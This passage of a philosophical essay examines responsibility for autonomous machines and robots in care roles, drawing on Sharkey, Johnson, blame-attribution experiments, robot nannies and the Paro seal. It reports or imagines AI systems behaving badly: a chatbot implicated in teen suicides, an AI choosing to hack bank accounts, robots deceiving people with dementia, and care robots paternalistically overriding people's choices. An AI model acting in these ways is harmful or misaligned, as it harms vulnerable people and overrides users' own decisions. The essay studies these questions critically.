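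Johnson also excluded machines because, she argued, acting requires beliefs, desires, and an intention to act, which comes from freedom. She admitted that this freedom is "somewhat mysterious" in humans, and that we have no way of knowing whether a computer's unpredictability resembles it. That supports doubt about machine responsibility, but not her conclusion that computers can never be independent moral agents.

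### When the machine has learned its behaviour

Johnson considered a program that searches the internet for vulnerable computers and plants a worm in each. The program learns which techniques work on which machines, until neither its designer nor its user knows exactly how it gets in. She thought this changed nothing, because the program "learns as it was programmed to learn". Sharkey likewise argued that people choose how to train a robot, and that letting it make unpredictable decisions is itself a human decision. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf went further in *The ethics of designing artificial agents* (2008), arguing that the designer keeps strong moral responsibility even for an agent that can modify all its own rules.

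According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, Andreas Matthias argued that the less people can control what a machine does, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible for it. Matthias, whose objections to Arkin's governor Sharkey reported, called the result a "responsibility gap". Johnson's own account of agency also seems to lead to such a gap, since she accepts that people are not responsible for consequences they could not foresee.

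She responds that the designer and user of such a program are taking a risk. They can't foresee which computer it will damage, or how, but they can foresee that it will do things they did not expect. Someone who lets an untrained dog loose in a park takes the same kind of risk. This argument closes most of the gap in responsibility, but it doesn't cover cases where the makers tested a machine carefully, had good reason to release it, and it still hurt someone. Perhaps nobody deserves blame then, though somebody may still owe the victim compensation.

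Courts are now dealing with behaviour of this kind. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) describes the cases of two American teenagers who took their own lives in 2024 and 2025. Both had become emotionally dependent on a chatbot, one on Character.AI and the other on ChatGPT, and had told it about their suicidal thoughts. The families blame the chatbots, whose replies no programmer wrote, but the court cases are against the companies that created them, so blaming a machine evidently doesn't rule out legal action against its maker.

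Even if humans are responsible for what a robot does, it may not be clear which humans. Noel Sharkey noted that when a robot weapon goes wrong, the blame might belong to the commander who sent it, the programmer, the manufacturer or the policymakers who chose to deploy it. This was one of his reasons for wanting to ban such weapons. If responsibility is assigned to people in general and each person can blame someone else, nobody may be held responsible in practice.

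### Whether the word changes whom people blame

The Sharkeys' own writing offers only one case that comes close to evidence that calling a robot ethical misleads people. Two legal scholars, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, argued against banning autonomous weapons partly because roboticists were working on algorithms to tell soldiers from civilians and to keep civilian harm proportionate. Noel Sharkey found that they cited only Arkin, who was not researching either problem and had only suggested that machines would one day solve them. Talk of an "ethical" robot may have misled Anderson and Waxman, or they may simply have misread Arkin.

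Recent experiments have tested the related question of how people divide blame when a machine acts more or less independently. Carro and Lagnado gave British and American participants a story in which an AI system hacks into bank accounts. About 160 people each read one of three versions and rated the AI and its user for blame from 0 to 100. In the table, the size of the gap is the average difference between the two ratings divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Values around 0.5 usually count as medium and those above 0.8 as large.

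| What happened in the story | Blame for AI | Blame for user | Size of gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User told the AI to make money by hacking | 47.4 | 86.7 | 0.96 |
| User told the AI to make money; the AI chose hacking | 73.7 | 49.7 | 0.48 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 73.2 | 49.4 | 0.44 |

The user gets 37 points less blame when the AI picks the method. Although this looks like what Sharkey feared, it may be fair, because a user who asks for money has done less wrong than one who orders a theft. The stories varied what the AI did, not what it was called, so they don't show whether calling a robot ethical changes how much people blame the user.

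Other results from the same study suggest that people do not readily overlook the humans involved. When Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, participants saw the human as more of a cause than the AI, even where both had done the same thing. When they added the developer to the story, participants judged the developer highly causal and saw the user, but not the AI, as less of a cause than before.

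Perceived mind seems to matter as well as independence. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study by Joo, which found that people who see more of a mind in an AI blame it more and hold the human less accountable. This is closer to Sharkey's worry, because calling a robot "ethical" might lead people to see a mind in it, though nobody has yet shown that it does. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that companies could escape blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent", but acknowledges that controlled studies of the effects of human-like framing are still needed.

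The evidence is clearer on what happens to the blame that people put on a machine. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors. Each judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, and divided the fault in percentages among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36% of the jurors gave the AI a share. The researchers then told all the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

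In 27% to 73% of the cases where jurors had blamed the AI, depending on how one counts, some of the AI's share of the blame went to the user or the victim rather than the company. This can cost victims money in the United States, because many states reduce a victim's compensation by the victim's own share of the fault, and some refuse it altogether if that share is above a threshold. Sharkey was concerned that people would offload responsibility onto robots. Blaming a machine can also shift responsibility onto victims, and so harm them even when everyone accepts that the machine can't pay.

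Still, almost two-thirds of the jurors gave the AI no blame, and Nguyen and colleagues did not vary how they described the AI. To test Sharkey's claim directly, researchers would need to tell two groups about the same accident, in which a robot fails to stop someone falling into a hole. They would call it an "ethical robot" for one group and a "collision-avoidance robot" for the other, then compare how much each group blamed the robot, its operator and its maker.

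There is even less evidence about trust. According to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, some machine ethicists recommend artificial moral agents because they would increase public trust. Sharkey expects much the same effect but considers it dangerous. Winfield doubts the effect exists and points out, in Poulsen and colleagues, that nobody has run the field trials that would settle the question. He thinks an older woman would come to trust her care robot if it could explain its actions and then behaved as she expected, whether or not anyone called it ethical. If he is right, the label matters most to people who never live with the robot, such as politicians who vote on it or managers who buy it for care homes.

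## Whether to keep robots out of moral roles, with care as the main case

Managers who buy robots for care homes also have to decide what jobs to give them. Sharkey saw two ways to respond to the robots of 2017. Researchers could go on trying to build robots with some ethical ability, or people could work out which situations and social roles robots are unfit for and keep them out. She thought both had something to offer but that the second was more responsible. Her reasoning was roughly this:

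1. Some jobs need moral understanding.
2. Robots lack that understanding, and there is little evidence that they will soon have it.
3. Whoever puts a robot in such a job is responsible for the results.
4. So people should keep robots out of such jobs.

Killing in war is the obvious example of a moral role. Sharkey added looking after children and older people, teaching, and even tending a bar. Teachers have to decide which behaviour to punish, and bartenders have to decide whom to stop serving. She wanted limits on robots in such roles "before it is too late".

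Sharkey granted that trying to program ethics into machines would teach researchers something about ethics, because they would have to spell out their assumptions. She was less impressed by a proposal from Wendell Wallach, a leading advocate of moral machines, that engineers find the limits of these machines by testing them. He expected the tests to show whether a robot without emotions or a grasp of other minds missed something morally important. Sharkey replied that developers would rather show off a robot's strengths than look for its weaknesses, and that the weaknesses are usually obvious anyway. It would make little sense to test whether Winfield's robot could stop another robot running out of energy, because nobody had programmed it to. Developers also don't need to leave children with an unfeeling robot nanny for long periods to learn that doing so harms them.

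She is right about the nanny. But developers' bias is a reason to use independent testers, and a robot's weaknesses are obvious only when people can read its rules. Hundt and colleagues tested language models and found what nobody could have learned by reading the models' code, and their written tests put no one at risk.

### The scissors and the kitchen chair

Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, ask whether a robot looking after a child could tell if she has picked up scissors for a craft project or is about to poke them into a toaster. The robot would have to see the scissors, work out what she means to do, and choose whether to ignore her, warn her, call an adult or take the scissors away.

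Even a robot that read intentions well would often be wrong when it stepped in, because real danger is rare. Suppose a child picks up scissors 1,000 times and is about to do something dangerous five of those times, and the robot judges correctly 95% of the time. It would catch about five dangerous cases but also react to about 50 harmless ones, so roughly nine in ten of its interventions would be mistaken. These mistakes matter a good deal if the robot grabs the scissors, but hardly at all if it only says "careful" or calls a parent.

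In *The crying shame of robot nannies* (2010), Sharkey and Sharkey accept that it would be hard to object to a robot stopping a child from running into traffic. They worry about what else the robot would classify as dangerous, and imagine one that takes away a child's doughnuts to prevent obesity.

Adults are an even harder case, because they have a right to take some risks. In *Granny and the robots* (2012), the Sharkeys consider an older person who climbs on a chair to reach a cupboard. A robot could gently hold her back. That would be an insult if she is steady on her feet and values her independence, but it might be a kindness if she is confused and has forgotten that she fell last week. The robot would detect the same movement in both cases. A robot or "smart home" that kept her indoors for her own safety could imprison her without trial.

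The best solution the Sharkeys describe doesn't use a robot. Roger Orpwood's team recorded the habits of a man with dementia, consulted his daughter and care workers, and then fitted out a home for him with an automatic system. If he left the cooker or taps on, the system turned them off, but he could override it. When he got out of bed at night, the toilet light came on and a voice prompted him to go. If he went near the front door at night, he heard a recording of his daughter encouraging him to go back to bed, and if he left anyway, the system alerted the staff. He slept better and his continence improved. This was only one man, but people who knew him had made the moral decisions in advance, except the hardest, which was left to the staff on duty. Sharkey's second response can therefore allow many uses of machines in care.

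### Robot nannies

When the Sharkeys wrote about robot nannies, companies in South Korea and Japan were already selling childcare robots that could play games, recognise faces and hold a limited conversation. The Sharkeys worried about robots as the main or only carer, because a robot that entertains a child and keeps her safe would let her parents stay away for longer than a television does. They did not object to robots as toys or in lessons and therapy.

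Children take to robots easily. The 2010 paper describes a study in which a small humanoid robot spent five months in a day-care centre. Children aged 10 to 24 months touched it more than they touched or hugged a teddy bear or a motionless toy robot. In another study, preschool children said much the same things about a robot dog and a stuffed dog, but mistreated the stuffed dog 184 times and the robot 39 times.

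The Sharkeys doubted that such bonds would be good for a child. According to attachment theory, children become securely attached to a carer who notices what they need and responds promptly. A robot might detect that a child is crying without detecting whether she has lost a toy or somebody has hurt her. The Sharkeys concluded that a child left with a robot would at best form an insecure attachment, and would more probably develop an attachment disorder.

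Nobody could ethically run the experiment, so their evidence is indirect. Researchers in Romania randomly assigned children in institutions either to move to foster families or to stay where they were. Children raised in institutions performed far worse intellectually than children raised by their own families. In the 1950s, Harry Harlow raised baby monkeys with dummy mothers made of wire or covered in cloth. The babies clung to the cloth dummies and were braver when one was near, but they grew up rocking, clutching themselves and behaving abnormally towards other monkeys.

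Harlow's monkeys show that a young animal can love something that is bad for it, so a toddler's hugs are poor evidence that a robot is a good carer. But both studies involved extreme deprivation, so they are evidence about children raised by robots and tell us very little about a child who spends an hour with one before her parents get home. The Sharkeys accepted that occasional use might do no more harm than a few hours of television. They also reported that monkeys developed more normally when the dummy hung from the ceiling and swung, which suggests that even a little responsiveness helps, and a modern robot can respond far more than a swinging dummy.

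In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, Bryson agreed with much of the Sharkeys' paper but thought its main conclusion exaggerated the threat. The Sharkeys replied in *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door* (2010) that they had wanted to start a conversation among researchers, and described themselves as caught in the middle ground.

The Sharkeys accepted the defence that robot nannies are better than neglect, but only as a last resort in places like the Romanian orphanages. They feared that others would use the same argument wherever money was short and children really needed more staff. They also doubted that existing law would prevent overuse. A British court had convicted two parents of neglect for leaving a 16-month-old alone for up to three hours on about three occasions, although the child came to no physical harm. The Sharkeys thought that negligence would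 have been difficult to prove if a robot had been watching, and the parents could have talked to the child through it and got home within minutes.

### Robots for older people

*Granny and the robots* lists six worries about using robots to care for older people: less human contact, a feeling of being treated as an object, loss of privacy, loss of liberty, deception that treats adults like infants, and confusion about who is responsible when an older person controls the robot. But the Sharkeys rejected a blanket ban because they also saw benefits.

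One of their examples comes from a British parliamentary report. A woman visiting her husband in hospital found him almost in tears because he had been asking for a urine bottle for an hour and a half. The nurse told her not to worry because staff would have changed the sheets. A robot wheelchair that took him to the toilet when he called it would have spared him this, and some people might prefer a machine to a nurse for such help. The benefit depends on who controls the robot. If staff used one to move him without asking, he would have even less control than before.

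Sharkey's 2014 paper *Robots and human dignity* turned this into a general test based on the "capability approach", which judges how well people's lives are going by what they are able to do and be. A robot supports an older person's dignity if it expands what they can do and be, and damages their dignity if it restricts this. The wheelchair passes the test if the man can summon it but fails if the staff program it to keep him in his room.

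Robert and Linda Sparrow took a stricter view in *In the hands of machines?* (2006), arguing that it is unethical to try to replace genuine social interaction with robots. They opposed even robot floor cleaners, because a human cleaner is someone to talk to. They also expected financial pressure to reduce human contact regardless of what the robots could do. The Sharkeys shared this concern about financial pressure but thought rules could help, such as limiting how long someone may be left alone with a robot and requiring robots to ask permission before moving anyone.

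The robot with the best evidence of benefit is Paro, a furry seal that moves its tail and opens and closes its eyes when stroked. Sharkey and Wood pointed to a growing number of studies reporting benefits for people with dementia, other care home residents and their carers. The Sharkeys had already warned in 2012 that studies of robot pets often compared them with very little. They argued that a prisoner in solitary confinement might be glad of a robot but would gain far more from friendly company. They wanted robots compared with alternatives such as a visitor who holds the person's hand and chats.

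They later cited *The psychosocial effects of a companion robot* by Robinson and colleagues (2013) as evidence of Paro's benefits. The trial randomly assigned 40 residents of an Auckland care home either to sessions with Paro, for an hour twice a week over 12 weeks, or to the home's normal activities. Loneliness fell in the Paro group compared with the other group. Comparing Paro with normal activities was fairer than comparing it with no activity, though 40 people is a small sample.

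In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle and colleagues (2017) studied Paro with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. Some homes used Paro, some used the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and some continued their usual care. Residents with a seal had it for 15 minutes, three times a week, for ten weeks. Those with the working robot looked at it and talked to it more than those with the switched-off seal. Paro also did somewhat better than usual care on mood and agitation, but not clearly better than the switched-off seal. The comfort may therefore come more from having something soft to hold than from the lifelike behaviour that could make people think the seal is fond of them.

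### Deception that nobody intended

Whether Paro deceives people is disputed. The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper hold that deception means creating a false belief on purpose, and that a robot's design is deceptive only if it misleads people into thinking the robot is a real animal or person. They see no deception in Paro because people don't need to believe it is a real seal to be comforted by it.

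Sharkey and Sharkey reply that deception does not require intent. Birds leave the viceroy butterfly alone because it looks like the monarch, which they avoid eating, but the viceroy does not intend to deceive them. Toymakers design baby dolls for children, but some people with dementia believe the doll they are given is a real baby and give up their bed so that it can sleep. The Sharkeys argue that a robot likewise deceives a person who comes to believe that it cares about her, even if its makers only wanted to entertain her.

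The butterfly example shows that people use "deceive" where there is no intention. But nobody blames a butterfly, so Sorell and Draper could accept the example and still say that blame requires intention. The Sharkeys' better argument is that makers are partly responsible for false beliefs they should have foreseen. This is a charge of negligence, which doesn't require intention. The two sides also have different false beliefs in mind. Hardly anyone thinks Paro is a real seal, but a woman who knows it is a machine may still believe that it misses her when she is away.

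Sorell and Draper think deception by a robot is wrong when somebody uses it to manipulate others for their own ends, while the Sharkeys think it is wrong when it causes harm, whatever anyone intended. For example, a person might neglect her friends for a robot, or tell it secrets that its maker then collects. Her family might visit less because she seems to have company. People who overestimate what a robot understands might put it in charge of a classroom. The Sharkeys had suggested in 2012 that older people might knowingly play along with a robot pet, which complicates the charge of deception. In 2020 they still thought knowingly playing along was harmless, but less likely among the very young and people with cognitive problems.

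Public opinion seems closer to the Sharkeys on what makes deception wrong. In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (2024), Rosero and colleagues, including Malle, gave each of 498 people one of three stories. A care robot told a woman with Alzheimer's disease that her dead husband would be home soon, a cleaning robot filmed people without telling them, or a shop robot complained of pain while moving furniture. Participants disapproved most of the secret filming and least of the lie to the patient, which many defended because it spared her distress. They found the pretended pain about as deceptive as that lie but disapproved of it more. For the deceptions they found unacceptable, they tended to blame the robot's developers or owners. But participants were judging stories, not being deceived themselves, so the study cannot show what people with dementia come to believe about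 a robot, or whether it harms them.

The Sharkeys propose that regulators treat robots for sensitive uses somewhat like medicines. Uses involving babies, young children and vulnerable older people would be illegal unless the maker had convincing evidence of benefit. They reject the milder idea of requiring robots to keep reminding people that they are machines, because people might become attached anyway and the reminders could spoil the comfort the robots provide.

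This proposal puts the burden of proof in the right place, but robots differ from medicines in how much their effects depend on the setting. A pill does much the same thing in a well-staffed care home as in a badly staffed one. Paro might start conversations in a well-staffed home but replace visitors in a badly staffed one, and a trial before it goes on sale would not show how a home will use it. Regulators would therefore also need rules about use, like the limits on time alone with a robot that the Sharkeys suggested in 2012. Accepting the proposal also means accepting part of Wallach's argument, since makers can't show that a robot benefits people without testing it on them. No ethical trial could provide this evidence for robots that raise infants, so the ban on them would in effect be permanent.

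### Whether care needs moral machines

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also support restriction, but with a different argument. They examined six reasons that machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents, found none convincing, and called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly reason about ethics. They pointed out that a machine can be useful in a morally serious situation without making the moral decisions. A therapy dog comforts people in a care home, and nobody expects it to think about ethics. A program called Corti listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, but the human operator decides what to do. Winfield thought the moratorium premature because nobody had begun to develop such robots commercially.

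Adam Poulsen, in the collection of replies by Poulsen and colleagues, argues that care is a special case because there are too few carers and good care has to fit the person. A robot that ignored people's values might not notice when someone needed company. Poulsen would let care robots adapt to each person's values, but only within situations that designers have set in advance, and with safety always taking priority. His example is a self-driving wheelchair that lets an impatient user steer but takes back control if the user is about to hit someone. He also reports a study with 102 participants in which a robot designed to respect individual values proved acceptable and usable.

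The wheelchair example is closer to Sharkey's position than Poulsen suggests. The wheelchair's designers decided that independence matters but avoiding collisions matters more, and the wheelchair applies their decision. Alejandro Rosas similarly argues in the same collection that a healthcare robot can respond to a patient's needs by following fixed rules, without moral reasoning of its own. The shortage of carers is a good reason to build robots that lift, fetch and clean, so that people have more time for each other. The shortage supports letting robots make moral decisions only when no person is available to make them.

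In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan reject general arguments for or against artificial moral agents and want people to decide based on context. They argue that safe design is not enough when a robot could cause harm by doing nothing, when it has to weigh one person's safety against another's, or when safety conflicts with another value, such as a patient's freedom to refuse medicine. In those cases, a robot may need to make the moral judgment itself if asking a human would be too slow or otherwise impractical. Their main example is a driverless car about to crash.

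Van Wynsberghe and Robbins describe an older person who asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, and they think it is unclear what a good robot would do. Formosa and Ryan reply that a human relative would usually pour the wine, out of respect for the person's choice, and that a robot able to consider this would do better than one that follows a crude rule.

Under their test, robots would make fewer moral decisions in care than on the road. Decisions about the wine or the refused pill can usually wait while the robot calls someone. A fire or a fall needs an immediate response, but people mostly agree in advance on what to do. The hard case is the woman on the kitchen chair at night, when nobody answers the robot's call. Sharkey would say a robot should not be her only carer, but keeping the robot out would leave her on the chair with no help. A sensible robot would offer to fetch whatever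 she wants from the cupboard, warn her if she refuses, and keep trying to reach someone, without holding her back. Its designers could decide all of this beforehand. Formosa and Ryan also urge caution about handing the care of vulnerable people to robots, so they and Sharkey disagree less about care than their titles suggest.

### If robots became morally competent

If robots came to judge situations as well as a good human carer does, Sharkey's second premise would be false, even if robots still weren't moral agents. She based her restriction on the gap between what robots can do and what the job requires, so the restriction should loosen, one job at a time, as the gap closes. Language models have already narrowed the gap for written dilemmas.

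If a robot could reliably tell a child's craft project from an accident with a toaster, the child would be just as safe whether or not the robot felt anything, though Sharkey might repeat that moral understanding needs feelings. Someone would still have to be responsible for what the robot did, as hospitals already are for their equipment.

Some objections to robot care don't depend on robots having bad judgment, so they would still apply to a wise robot. A woman whose only companion was a wise robot would still have no human company. Her family would have a better excuse for staying away, and she would find it easier to believe that the robot cared about her. These are reasons to limit how far robots replace people, even if robots could be trusted with more decisions.

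Infants are the most difficult case. If secure attachment depends only on a carer who notices what a child needs and responds well, a competent robot might provide it, and the Sharkeys' argument from 2010 would lose much of its force. The argument would keep its force if a child also needs a carer who loves her. Nobody can ethically test which is true by letting robots raise children, so there would still be good reason to keep robots out of that role.
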